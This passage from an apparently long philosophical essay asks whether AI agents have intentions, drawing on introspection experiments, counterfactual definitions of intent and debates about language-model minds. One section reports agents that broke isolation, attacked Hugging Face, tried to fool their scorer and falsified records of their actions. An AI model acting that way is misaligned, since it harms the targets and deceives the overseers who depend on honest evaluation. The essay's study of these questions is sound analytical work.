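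This is evidence that what models write about themselves can be accurate, but an accurate forecast or self-description does not amount to an intention. A closer parallel to the human studies would be to ask an agent what it intends to do about a task, let it work for several hours, and check whether it followed its plan, changed it for a reason, or departed from it for no reason.

### Words the model did not choose

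Lindsey, who works at Anthropic, also tested whether models can tell which of their words they meant to write. A Claude model read a sentence, such as "The painting hung crookedly on the wall", and had to give the word that came to mind. Lindsey put an unrelated word, such as "bread", in the model's reply, then asked the model whether it had meant to say that word or had said it by accident. The model typically answered that it was an accident.

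Lindsey then repeated the conversation, but added a pattern associated with bread to the model's activations while it read the sentence. He had found this pattern by comparing the model's activations for "Tell me about bread" with its average activations for other words. The model now accepted "bread" as intended more often, and made up a reason for having thought of it.

Across 50 pairs of sentences and words, the model disowned its reply less often when Lindsey planted the matching word than when Lindsey planted a different word or none at all. Planting the word after the reply, while asking the question, had no such effect. So the model's answer to the question depends partly on its activations from before the word appeared, not just on how likely "bread" was as a reply in that conversation. The effect was strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models in the study.

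Lindsey stresses that these abilities are unreliable. In a separate test, he told models that he might plant a concept in their activations and asked whether they detected one. With the best settings, Opus 4.1 detected and correctly named the concept only about 20% of the time, although it never falsely reported one in 100 trials with nothing planted. Each experiment used only one or a few wordings of the prompt, and models never encounter planted concepts in normal use. The planted activation patterns may also have represented something to the model besides the intended word.

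The planted pattern may not resemble an intention. The task was to give the word that came to mind, so if the pattern only brought bread to mind, "bread" would still be a reasonable reply, and the model could infer that it had meant to say the word. Lindsey suggests a simple mechanism that checks whether a word fits what the earlier activations predicted. In any case, when the model accepted the word as intended, it was wrong, because Lindsey had chosen it. Some of Desmurget's patients made a similar mistake when electrical stimulation convinced them that they had moved. A report of an intention can depend on a real inner state and still be mistaken about what caused the behaviour.

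### What the agents at Hugging Face were trying to do

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from each other, but about 1,200 of them had found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those joined the attack. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, tries to explain why in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning.

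METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted to find out how the test was scored, and were less interested in stealing the answers. It used AI analysts to label the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several motives:

| Motive in the agent's reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
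| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The analysts judged that the main motive was to learn about the scorer in about 60 of the 100 cases, and to find solutions or records of other attempts in about 30.

The agents' behaviour supports METR's general conclusion. Within hours of starting to exchange messages, they had worked out how to produce the correct final answer to any of their tasks. But they wrote that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject an answer obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI ran no such check, so they could have passed by submitting what they had. Instead, they spent days trying to fool the scorer, which makes little sense if they only wanted answers but is what one would expect if they believed what they had written.

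The figures for individual agents are much less certain. METR did not have time to check the labels carefully, and found that the two leading motives were often hard to tell apart. The analysts were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model as about 5% of the agents in the incident. They often accepted an agent's view of its own actions uncritically, and METR could not rule out that they had lied. Many agents had no clear idea of how the attack would help them. One acknowledged that the attack was outside the task's scope, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." That might be the agent's reason for joining or an excuse for something it was going to do anyway.

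The agents do not seem to have disguised their reasoning on purpose. They put a lot of work into falsifying the record of their actions, but showed no sign of trying to alter their written thoughts. METR suggests this may be because OpenAI tries to avoid training on those thoughts. But a model can produce false reasons without trying to deceive anyone, as the steered models did.

Some of the reasoning also shows agents reconsidering their commitments. One agent had promised to run an experiment for the group that would almost certainly make it fail its own task. It tried to delay by two hours, and another agent pressed it to keep its word. The first agent wrote that its gut was against throwing away its remaining budget but that fairness favoured going ahead, and concluded, "We'll honor." Bratman would expect an intention to resist reconsideration in this way, but METR did not confirm that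 the agent ran the experiment.

METR also could not test whether the written reasons had caused the behaviour. About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI deactivated after the incident. METR therefore could not restart an agent just before it joined the attack, delete what it had written about the scorer, and see whether it still took part.

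## Defining intention by choices instead of inner states

If METR had been able to restart the agents that broke into Hugging Face, it could have tested their motives without relying on their written reasoning. The test would have been to tell an agent exactly how the scorer worked and see whether it still joined the attack. If it didn't, it had probably been after that information. If it did, it must have had another reason, or no clear reason at all.

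Several definitions of intention use tests of this kind. They are based on how an agent's choices depend on its circumstances and do not require an inner representation.

### Predicting a system from its goals

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that people can predict a chess program's next move in several ways. They could trace the electricity through the computer or read the code, but it is far easier to assume that the program wants to win and knows the rules, and then look for the best move. Dennett called this strategy the intentional stance. In his view, a system has goals and beliefs if people can reliably predict its behavior this way, whatever the mechanism inside.

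The stance does not justify ascribing goals to a stone, because saying that it wants to stay where it is adds nothing to what its weight already predicts. *The structure of intentional action* (Pandžić, Broersen and Aarts, 2026) discusses a formal version of the stance by McGregor and colleagues, in which an observer ascribes beliefs and goals to a system when doing so describes its behaviour accurately and compactly. The goals are part of the observer's description, not a property of the system. Under the goal-representation definition, by contrast, the delivery robot has its goal whether or not anyone finds it useful to describe the robot that way.

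The intentional stance does not always pick out a single goal. Suppose a man burns down his house to collect the insurance, and the fire also destroys his neighbour's car. An observer who thought he was trying to destroy the car could have predicted the fire just as well. To find out which result he was trying to bring about, the observer has to ask what he would have done if things had been different.

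### If the outcome were coming anyway

In *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) start from the idea that someone intends a result of her action if she would not have acted had the action made no difference to that result. To apply this, they need a model of what causes what, the probabilities the agent assigns, and her utilities (numbers for how much she values each result).

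Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, refine the idea. (This is Francis Rhys Ward, not Zina Ward, whose account of directive representation came up earlier.) In slightly simplified notation, the core of their definition is

EU(π) ≤ EU(π̂; Y as under π, in W).

Here π is the policy the agent follows, and π̂ is one of the alternatives in a chosen reference set. EU is expected utility, the sum of the possible utilities, each multiplied by its probability. Y is a set of results that includes the one in question, and W is a set of ways chance could turn out. On the right-hand side, the agent follows π̂, but in the cases covered by W everything in Y happens just as it would have under π. If π̂ is then at least as good as π, the agent's reason for choosing π over π̂ was to bring about Y in those cases. To keep out irrelevant results, Y and W must also be minimal,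 meaning that the inequality no longer holds if anything is removed from either set.

In the fire case, suppose the payout is worth 100 to the man, starting the fire costs him 10, and he does not care about the car.

| What would happen anyway | Utility if he burns the house | Utility if he does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Neither result | 90 | 0 |
| The payout | 90 | 100 |
| The loss of the car | 90 | 0 |
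| Both | 90 | 100 |

If the payout were coming anyway, he would do better to leave the house alone, so he intended the payout. He would still start the fire if the car were going to be lost anyway, so the loss of the car was a side effect, even if he foresaw it. The last row also satisfies the inequality, but the car makes no difference there, so the minimality condition removes it.

He also intended the house to burn, as a means to the payout. If lightning were about to strike the house, he could collect the payout without doing anything. Similarly, according to Ward and colleagues, a robot that must stay on to fetch the coffee intends to resist being switched off.

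Now suppose he hates his neighbour, and the loss of the car is worth 20 to him. Burning the house yields 110. Doing nothing would yield 100 if only the payout were certain, and 20 if only the loss of the car were certain, so in either case he would still burn the house. If both were certain, doing nothing would yield 120 and he would stay at home. He therefore intended both the payout and the loss of the car.

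The set W lets the definition handle actions that may fail. For example, suppose an operation saves 20% of patients, all of whom would die without it. If a life saved is worth 100 and operating costs 5, operating yields 15 on average. If the patients whom surgery would save were going to survive anyway, withholding it would yield 20 on average, which is better than operating. If the others were going to die anyway, withholding it would still yield 0, which is worse. So the surgeon intends survival when the operation succeeds, but does not intend death when it fails.

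### Answers that depend on the model

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss a case where their own definition gives the wrong answer. A student can study for an exam, which takes effort she values at −1. Studying will get her good grades, worth 10 to her, and the grades will get her a job, also worth 10, so studying yields 19. If she were going to get good grades anyway, the job would follow, and not studying would yield 20. Guaranteeing the grades is enough to make her stop studying, but guaranteeing only the job is not, because without studying she would miss the grades and have only 10. The minimal set therefore contains the grades and leaves out the job. By the definition, she does not intend to get the job, although it is plainly one of her reasons for studying. Ward and colleagues keep the minimality condition, and their definition gives the same result in cases like this, where no outcome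 depends on chance.

To solve this, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner add the student's sense of accomplishment to the model as a separate result of the grades. Accomplishment and the job then form a minimal set, and she intends both. This works, but it is odd that whether a student intends to get a job should depend on whether the modeler included her sense of accomplishment.

Whether an outcome counts as intended also depends on which alternatives the choice is compared with. In another example, a man can take a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend, or one that pays the same and pleases his parents. He values the money at 5, his girlfriend's admiration at 3, his parents' happiness at 2 and working itself at -1. He takes the first job. Compared with not working at all, he intended both to earn the money and to impress his girlfriend. Compared with taking the other job, he intended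 only to impress her, since he would have earned the money either way. Both answers seem reasonable, because the first explains why he works at all and the second explains why he chose that job.

Their treatment of Davidson's climber is less convincing. They argue that by the time his nerves made him let go of the rope, he had no alternative, and that an agent with only one possible action does not perform it intentionally. But a theory of intentional action has to explain whether he could still have held on, and here the person who draws up the model just assumes an answer.

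### Trying the test on programs

Researchers often do not know a program's utilities, so Ward and colleagues also give a version of the definition that uses only behaviour. They guarantee an outcome in advance, rather than making it worthless as in a devaluation test, and see whether the agent changes its policy. They prove that the two versions of the definition agree if the agent always adapts in the best possible way and changes its policy only when the new one is strictly better.

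They apply the test to CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs towards a coin while avoiding obstacles. Other researchers had trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When they put the coin directly in front of the agent, it carried on to the end of the level, so getting the coin was not its aim, or at least not a sufficient reason for running there. To rule out the coin as part of a larger set of reasons, they would have had to test every combination of outcomes. An agent trained with coins in many places did change course in the same test.

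Ward and colleagues also tested GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023. A user who thought he was having a heart attack asked whether to chew some aspirin, and the model told him to call for help and not to treat himself. When he said an ambulance was on its way, it recommended the aspirin. By the behavioural definition, GPT-4 had intended to get him to seek help.

In another case, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive when a user asked, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it and named the explosive. Its behaviour changed once the outcome was certain, so taken at face value, it had intended to teach him to make explosives, which is harder to accept. Ward and colleagues suggest that it may not have recognised the instructions until the user named the explosive. Alternatively, it may have known what they were and weighed helpfulness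 against harm differently the second time, in which case teaching him may have been intentional after all. The added sentence did more than guarantee the outcome, and it is hard to write one for a language model that does only that. Deciding between the two explanations would require knowing what the model represented while it was translating, which the behavioural test was supposed to make unnecessary.

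### Foreseen side effects and the law

The loss of the neighbour's car was a side effect, but there are side effects that few people would excuse. A man puts a bomb on an aircraft to claim the aircraft's insurance. He has nothing against the passengers and would be just as happy if they survived. Under both counterfactual definitions, he does not intend to kill them.

Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, argues that a definition for use in court must go further than this. Lawyers distinguish direct intent, where the result is the person's purpose or a means to it, from oblique intent, where the person knows the result is virtually certain to follow. In English law, oblique intent can be enough for murder. Lawyers can work with such categories partly because, as Gervais and Nay (2026) argue in *The Phantom Agent*, legal intent has never simply described inner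 states.

The bomb might have only a small chance of going off. The passengers' deaths are then unlikely, but they are virtually certain if the man's plan succeeds. Ashton therefore counts a side effect as obliquely intended if the agent thinks it almost certain to follow either from the action or from the action's intended result. Intent depends on what the man believed, so it makes no difference if the police have secretly sold him a dud. Ashton's companion paper, *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (2021), adds oblique intent to Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's approach in a form that does not require knowing the agent's utilities.

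Ashton first lists ten things an algorithm needs before anyone can sensibly ask what it intends. It must be able to choose actions that change a measurable world, predict their results with a causal model of its own, make plans, and prefer some results to others. There also have to be workable notions of probability and cause, and an accepted model of the world to compare with the algorithm's. Given all that, a definition should meet twelve requirements:

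- The agent is aware of the result, or could be.
- It is free to choose a different action.
- It performs some action, and does not merely wish.
- There is a causal link between the action and the result.
- The agent foresees that link.
- A result it aims at may be unlikely, as when an assassin shoots from very far away.
- An agent that intends an end also intends the necessary means.
- Side effects can be obliquely intended.
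- Intending a future result requires a commitment to act.
- The agent's own view of what causes what is the one that counts.
- The intention exists at the time of the action, and nobody can add it afterwards.
- The intention does not depend on success.

The definition that Ward and colleagues propose meets several of these, but deliberately leaves out oblique intent. Ashton's own definition of direct intent, by contrast, is too broad. It counts a result as an "implicit aim" whenever the agent had another option that it expected to be less likely to cause that result. The man who burned down his house could have left it alone, which would have been much safer for the neighbour's car. Taken literally, the definition implies that he directly intended to destroy the car, so it no longer distinguishes aims from foreseen side effects.

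### How close a policy comes to the most harmful one

After a self-driving car hits a pedestrian, investigators may have the car's software and no idea what its goals were. Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, propose a score for this situation. They model the scene as a set of states, with the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and calculate three probabilities of a collision: P_π for the car's actual policy, P_max for the policy most likely to cause one, and P_min for the policy least likely to. The "intention quotient" is

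ρ = (P_π − P_min) / (P_max − P_min).

Suppose the most dangerous driving possible would cause a collision with probability 0.9, the most careful with probability 0.1, and the car's own policy with probability 0.7. Then ρ is (0.7 − 0.1)/(0.9 − 0.1), or 0.75. The denominator, 0.8, is the "scope of agency", which measures how much the car could have changed the probability of a collision. If the scope is tiny, even a high ρ shows very little.

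In the accident that Cano Córdoba and colleagues simulated, the road is slippery and a parked truck hides the pedestrian. The quotient was 0.73, but the scope was only 0.18, because the car could have done very little to avoid the collision. The researchers had decided to draw no conclusion if the scope was below 0.5 or the quotient was between 0.25 and 0.75, so they generated similar accidents, varying the ice, the pedestrian's caution and the truck. Over 21 scenarios, the car's average quotient was 0.86 and its average scope was 0.52, which they count as evidence that it meant to hit the pedestrian. A second driving policy had a quotient of 0.14, which is evidence that it did not. A third policy's quotient was still 0.53 after 100 scenarios, so they could not draw a conclusion about it.

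The method needs an accurate model of the environment, which is often unavailable, and a sensible set of alternative policies. Cano Córdoba and colleagues had to exclude policies that stop the car when no pedestrian is near, because otherwise the standard for careful driving would be a car that never moved. They acknowledge that their evidence of intention is incomplete because they do not know what the car believes.

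A more basic problem is that the quotient does not separate aims from side effects. If starting the fire was certain to destroy the neighbour's car, and nothing else would have destroyed it, the arsonist scores the maximum of 1 for destroying the car, the same as for collecting his payout. A self-driving car that ignored pedestrians to save time could also score high for hitting them. The quotient therefore seems more useful for showing that a collision was *not* the aim, because a policy that could easily have caused one but mostly avoided it is unlikely to have had that aim.

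### Five measures of a record of behaviour

Pandžić and colleagues go further by assuming nothing about the goal. Drawing on neuroscience, they choose five features of intentional action and match each with a quantity that researchers could calculate from a record of an agent's actions and surroundings.

| Feature | What the measure captures | Value expected in intentional action |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict | How uncertain the next action is, given the surroundings | Fairly high |
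| Control | How strongly events counted against an action that happened anyway | Several such events |
| Memory | How much past actions reveal about the next one | High |
| Endogeny | How much any single event reveals about the next action, given the previous action | Close to zero |
| Complexity | How much events reveal together beyond what they reveal separately | High |

To measure control, they use log₂(p(a|e)/p(a)), where p(a) is the usual probability of an action and p(a|e) is its probability given some event. Suppose a woman on her way to work keeps walking 80% of the time at a certain corner, but only 20% of the time when there is a banknote on the ground. If she walks past the banknote, the value is log₂(0.2/0.8) = −2, which means the banknote was misleading by two bits about what she would do, and she kept walking despite it.

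A choice is more complex when it depends on a combination of events. Suppose she goes running only when exactly one of her two friends is free, and each is free half the time, independently of the other. Knowing whether one friend is free doesn't help predict whether she will run, but knowing this about both is enough to tell. A reflex would depend on a single event, so it should have low complexity.

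No single feature is enough to establish intention. Someone who picks actions by rolling a die has a lot of conflict in this sense but no intention behind any particular choice. Pandžić and colleagues expect a random program to score high on conflict and low on almost everything else, and a program that learns a model of its environment and plans with it to score highest on the other four. They have not yet tested the measures on any agent.

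They also point out that using the measures requires deciding in advance where the agent ends and its environment begins, and that the measures treat actions as competing options, although people can do several things at once. The measures capture so little about the content of a goal that even perfect scores would not show whether the arsonist wanted the money or the car. Most of them also describe a pattern over many actions, so they could reveal little about a man who commits arson only once.

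### Where choices and inner states come apart

The choice-based definitions have a clear practical advantage with systems like GPT-4, whose activations outsiders cannot read. The counterfactual ones also help identify which outcome motivated an action, which probes do not show. The arsonist probably pictured both the payout and the burning car before he struck a match, and a probe that found both pictures would not show which one motivated him. We can distinguish them by asking what he would have done if the payout had been coming anyway.

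But the two approaches can give different answers. A machine could choose its actions by looking them up in an enormous table that lists the best action for the arsonist in every situation, including those where the payout is already certain. It would pass the behavioural test without storing the payout as a goal anywhere. Ward and colleagues cite a result by Richens and Everitt that any system which adapts almost optimally to changes in its environment must encode an approximate causal model of that environment. The machine would therefore contain such a model, but a causal model describes what fires lead to without specifying whether to start one.

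A system can also fail the behavioural test but have an intention under the goal-representation definition. The single-minded delivery robot would keep going even if a porter were certain to bring the parcel to room 214 by three anyway. By the behavioural test, it does not intend the parcel to arrive, just as it would fail a devaluation test despite its stored goal. The goal-representation definition seems right here, because the robot has the aim and is only bad at detecting when it could stop.

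The choice-based definitions are weakest on intentions that nobody has acted on. The formula starts from the policy an agent actually follows, so it provides little basis for attributing an intention to Davidson's man who intends to build a squirrel house and never begins. Ward and colleagues say they are defining the intention with which an agent acts, which they distinguish from intentions for the future. Their definition still covers the later steps of a plan, because a policy includes later decisions as well as the present one.

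Ashton goes further and denies that anyone intends to win the lottery before buying a ticket. That suits criminal law, where a plan alone is not enough for an attempt. It is hard to believe as a general claim, because the woman who chose Daytona Beach intended to go there as soon as she decided, before she booked anything. Ashton partly addresses this with "ulterior intent", which an agent has if it is committed now to acting in a certain way if the occasion arises, and would then intend the result. Engineers can establish that commitment in a program with a fixed policy by checking what the policy does on that occasion. But the woman's commitment has to last through weeks in which she does nothing about it, and it is hard to see what it could be except some state she is in.

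## Whether these states in AI systems are intentions

Philosophers disagree about whether the agent that moved a team meeting to Friday literally intended to do so, even when they agree about what it did. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) traces disputes of this kind to deeper disagreements about what language and cognition are.

### Representing the world and acting in it

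In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein split the question in two: whether language models have inner states that represent the world, and whether they have stable dispositions to act.

Goldstein and Levinstein think the answer to the first question is yes. Philosophers have variously held that a representation must carry information, affect behaviour, support sensible reasoning, mirror the structure of what it represents, or result from something like natural selection. They argue that language models meet all five conditions. One of their examples is a network that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without describing the rules or the board. The researchers used probes to predict from the network's activations whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. They had also left games with one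 of the four possible opening moves out of its training. The network did equally well on those games, so it had not just memorised games.

However, a representation of the board describes the board, as the woman's mental map describes her flat. She could have that map without intending to go anywhere.

Goldstein and Levinstein find the evidence on the second question inconclusive. Coding agents break a job into subgoals, write and test code, and try something else when a plan fails. This behaviour is hard to describe without mentioning beliefs and intentions. But it also depends on the agent's original training, its later fine-tuning, the developer's instructions and the user's request. These may conflict, and Goldstein and Levinstein think the agent could end up with a mix of tendencies rather than a coherent set of aims.

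### Five marks of an intention

In an interview on the AITEC Philosophy Podcast (*#26 Iwan Williams*), the philosopher Iwan Williams lists five features that philosophers associate with intentions. Intentions direct behaviour, can concern the distant future as well as the next few seconds, can be abstract or detailed, involve commitment, and contribute to planning.

Williams compares two kinds of inner state with this list. One is the function vector, which Eric Todd and colleagues found in models that had to continue a pattern. For example, a model given "rich, poor, young, old, big, small, up" answers "down". The researchers extracted a pattern of activation that seemed to represent the task of finding opposites. When they added it to a model reading only the word "common", the model answered "rare". The other candidate is the kind of feature that represents "rabbit" before a model writes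 the second line of a couplet.

Both kinds of state seem to direct behaviour, since they push the model towards a particular output. But a model reads the whole prompt before it writes anything, and a function vector that is active during the reading may only describe the task. In a stricter sense of "function", the heart's function is to pump blood because pumping blood helped earlier animals survive. A model that is learning to predict existing text writes none of its own, so the states that now direct its writing may not have developed for that purpose. This is less of a problem for models trained further on text they wrote themselves.

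The candidate states fit the role of intentions in planning fairly well, at least in the couplet. A feature for rhyming with "it" activates several suitable words, much as having an end leads a person to consider means, and "rabbit" then influences the words that lead up to it. The candidates also vary in how abstract they are and how far ahead they extend, though a few words is a much shorter span than many human plans cover.

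These states differ most from intentions in commitment. Rival endings such as "habit" stay active alongside "rabbit" and also influence what the model writes, whereas an intention would normally rule them out. Williams says that if the model wrote the line ten times, it might end it with "rabbit" seven times and something else the other three. He suspects that this difference is fundamental, because language models always have many features active at once, but he does not rule out that researchers will find a state that settles the matter.

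Williams concludes that these states resemble intentions in some respects but not others, and he doubts that the question has a clear yes-or-no answer. That seems right for the states he examined, which fit much of the minimal view of intention but not the demanding one. However, his evidence comes from word pairs and couplets. An agent that spends a day on a software project has far more chances to settle on something and stick to it, and we can infer little from couplets about whether it does.

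### Arguing from a simple answer

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, argue that language models are full agents, with beliefs, desires and intentions. They start from the everyday observation that when someone asks ChatGPT for the capital of France, it understands the question and answers it. They then draw the same inferences that people draw about each other. Someone who keeps giving correct answers probably knows the subject. Answering is an action, an action is good evidence of an intention, and whoever has an intention has a goal.

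They treat right answers as evidence of a mind, not as all there is to having one. If we find Jones standing over a corpse with a knife in his hand, we conclude that he is the murderer, even though an innocent explanation is possible. A sceptic about language models likewise needs to identify something people have and models lack, and show that it matters. Saying that a model is just predicting the next word is not enough, since a hundred-dollar bill is just dyed linen and cotton and is still worth a hundred dollars.

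Even if this argument succeeds, it gives little support to the idea that an intention is an inner representation of a goal. Cappelen and Dever think finding an inner mechanism is neither necessary nor sufficient for showing how a model thinks. They imagine discovering that an Argentina-shaped pattern of neurons fires whenever someone thinks about Aristotle. Nobody would conclude that the person was thinking about Argentina. They infer that calling an activation pattern a "dog snout" detector does not make it represent dog snouts.

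This is a good point about labels, but it applies less to states that researchers have altered. When researchers inject a feature for "green" and the line then ends in "green", the connection between the state and the word no longer depends only on the state's label.

### Goals that belong to someone else

The agent is moving the meeting because a user told it to. Goldstein and Levinstein worry that any desire we attribute to it just repeats the user's instructions.

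But an agent can have a goal that came from someone else. If a visitor asks for a glass of water and the woman at the desk goes to get one, she intends to get it. Cappelen and Dever point out that children acquire many of their interests from their parents, and those interests are still their own. They also suggest giving ChatGPT a chess position and asking it to choose whether to play to win or to lose. It can pick one and play accordingly. It chooses only because someone asked it to, not in light of some further interest, but people rarely choose their interests that way either.

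Agents also adopt goals that are not in their instructions. The agents that broke into Hugging Face spent days trying to fool a scorer, a strategy for succeeding that they came up with themselves.

Murray Shanahan and colleagues suggested in 2023 that we think of chatbots as role-playing, which raises a related objection. If chatbots are role-playing, the helpful assistant that intends to move the meeting is a character, and the model doesn't share its intentions, just as a novelist doesn't share the intentions of a thief in the novel.

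That may be true when a model writes a story, but playing a part does not make everything one does fictional. An actor who takes real money from a real bank while in costume has robbed it. Likewise, when the agent sends the invitation, the meeting is rescheduled. The objection does leave it unclear whether the intention belongs to the model or only to the assistant it is playing. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that a model's different performances might all serve one stable goal, such as pleasing the user. If so, the model should tend to abandon a role when the user stops enjoying it, which researchers could test.

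### Changes of wording and blank slates

Rewording a prompt slightly can change what a model does. Goldstein and Levinstein think this may be the most serious threat to attributing beliefs and desires to language models, because it is hard to see a system as pursuing one goal by various means if rephrasing a request changes the goal.

They offer two replies. The first is that each session may create a separate agent, so that the one playing chess wants to win and has no interest in the poem that another is writing. The second is that the model may have stable beliefs and goals and be lying when it answers inconsistently. The second reply is risky, because it could explain away almost any inconsistency. The first is more plausible, but it works only if behaviour is stable within a session.

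Researchers can measure how stable these states are. The model that Arghal and colleagues tested in mazes coped with rotated mazes but not always with mazes that contained useless keys, so a model can be stable under some changes and not others.

Treating each session as a separate agent would also mean that no intention outlasts a session. By late 2026, ChatGPT and Claude can carry information from one conversation to the next, and many agents save their plans in files that a later session can read, so Goldstein and Levinstein's description of current agents as starting each session with a blank slate is no longer true in general. A file might contain the line "When Ana replies, move the meeting to Friday". If the next session reads and acts on it, the file does much of what a stored intention does for a person. The commitment then depends on the model and the file together. A shopper who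 loses her list may still remember the butter, but if someone deletes the agent's file, a new session may have no trace of the plan.

An agent without memory can still have brief intentions, such as the intention to send the invitation it is working on. If a man decides to wave to a friend, waves, and forgets it a minute later, he did intend to wave.

### Borrowed meaning

A thermometer's reading of 22°C is about the temperature only because people built the thermometer and read it that way. Keshet (2026) argues in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* that language models are similar. They learn how words relate to other words, and whatever meaning their states have comes from us. If "Friday" means nothing to an agent, it can hardly intend to move a meeting to Friday.

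Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue in the other direction. They hold that words need certain intentions behind them to have literal meaning, and that language models cannot plausibly have those intentions, so what the models write is meaningless. Someone who accepts both arguments would be reasoning in a circle if they used the lack of meaning to rule out intentions and the lack of intentions to rule out meaning.

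Cappelen and Dever reply that people borrow meaning too. A person can think that quarks come in three colours because she learned the words from a community that already used them. Her perceptions also get their content partly from how evolution shaped her eyes and brain. Goldstein and Levinstein add that cats caused people to write about cats, so a causal chain connects cats to a model's activations. They also point out that many models now process images as well as text.

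Agents have an even more direct connection to the world. If the calendar agent enters the wrong date, it can read the calendar, notice the mistake and fix it, whereas a thermometer cannot do anything about a wrong reading. This seems enough for the agent's plan to be about that Friday, regardless of who invented the word. Keshet would still ask whether the plan means anything *to the agent*, and it is hard to say what observation could settle that.

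### Is sampling a choice?

Keshet also objects that a language model's random selection of tokens is not a choice. The software that runs the model usually picks each token at random, in proportion to the model's probabilities, so the same prompt can produce different replies. Keshet argues that a choice belongs to an agent who endorses it and can answer for it, and that randomness adds neither endorsement nor the ability to answer for the result.

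Keshet is right that randomness does not amount to choosing, but it doesn't prevent choosing either. On Schurger's model of the readiness potential, random fluctuations in the brain help determine when someone presses a button, but the person still presses it intentionally. Developers can also remove the randomness by having the software always take the most probable token, and Keshet would not say that this makes the output a choice.

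What the random draw decides matters more. Suppose the calendar agent runs 100 times and words its message differently each time, but always moves the meeting to Friday. Sampling has changed the wording but not the goal. If the agent moved the meeting 60 times and cancelled it 40 times, sampling would have decided the action, as it decides between "rabbit" and "habit".

Even a random draw can lead to a commitment. A woman who cannot choose between Daytona Beach and Poughkeepsie might toss a coin. Once she accepts the result, books a hotel there and stops comparing the two, she intends to go. Similarly, when a model choosing a day randomly draws the word "Friday", that word becomes part of its input, and it may plan everything else around it. To find out whether it is committed to Friday, we would need to see whether it keeps that day when a slightly better time becomes available on Thursday.

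Keshet also requires an agent to recognise its actions as its own, and he finds no evidence that language models do. But Lindsey's tests provide a little evidence of this recognition, since some of the Claude models tested could disown words they had not chosen, though not reliably.

This requirement fits moral responsibility, Keshet's main topic, better than it fits intention. A one-year-old who pulls a rug to get a toy cannot justify what she did, and nobody would hold her morally responsible for it, but Piaget considered the act a classic sign of intention.

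### Should researchers start with behaviour?

Goldstein and Levinstein and Williams use a similar method. They list the features of a mental state, look for an inner state of the model, and check how well it matches the list. In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) think such matches are too fragile, because different mental states can match the same list.

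Their best example is the difference between believing something and accepting it for some purpose. A defence lawyer might accept in court that her client is innocent without believing it. Whether or not she believes it, she represents him as innocent, and this guides what she says to the jury. To find out whether she believes it, we could see whether she would trust him with her savings. A probe that had only read her brain in court would not distinguish belief from acceptance.

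They make a similar criticism of what Williams says about commitment. He takes the influence of "habit" as a sign that the model has not settled on "rabbit". But people who have settled on a plan often keep another in reserve, and this affects how they carry out the first. The woman going to Daytona Beach might pay extra for a hotel room she can cancel.

This shows that considering an alternative is compatible with being committed. But people normally turn to a fallback plan only after the first plan fails, whereas the model sometimes writes "habit" when nothing has gone wrong with "rabbit". That looks more like being undecided. Researchers could investigate this by making "rabbit" impossible halfway through the line and measuring whether the influence of "habit" suddenly grows, which would require looking inside the model.

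Friedman and Duede recommend starting with behaviour and seeing how it changes with a model's training, prompts, tools and earlier conversation. They borrow an example from the neuroscientist John Krakauer and colleagues about weakly electric fish, which find objects in the dark by sensing distortions in their own electric field. Scientists had studied how the fish respond to signals that cover the whole body. They realised only by watching the fish hunt that such signals mostly came from other fish, and that prey affected a much smaller area. When they tried smaller signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

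The fish example supports the study of inner states just as well, since the scientists learned where to look by watching the fish's behaviour, then explained that behaviour by looking inside the fish. Friedman and Duede agree that research on inner states has some value, but they do not expect it to provide the largest part of the explanation.

The best answer to them is probably to combine the two methods, because behaviour can be as ambiguous as activations and each can help to interpret the other. In the mazes that Arghal and colleagues used, an observer who saw only the model's wrong moves might have concluded that it was not trying to reach the goal, but many of those moves made sense given the map decoded from its activations.

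### The lesson of the signing apes

Some AI safety researchers study whether models scheme, or secretly pursue goals that people do not want them to have. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) warns that this research is repeating the mistakes of an earlier attempt to teach language to apes.

In the 1960s, Allen and Beatrix Gardner raised a chimpanzee called Washoe much like a child and taught her 132 signs. When she first saw a swan, she signed "water bird". This looked like a new phrase, but she might have been naming the water and then the bird, and researchers did not check how often apes would produce an apt combination by chance. Herbert Terrace later recorded every session with another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been unknowingly prompting Nim's signs. In one "sentence" of 16 signs, Nim did little more than ask for an orange repeatedly. He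 may simply have learned that signing a lot made food arrive sooner.

This history is a problem for Cappelen and Dever's argument, which relies on people being excellent at detecting mental states. The Gardners knew Washoe better than almost anyone, and their closeness to her seems to have made them worse judges.

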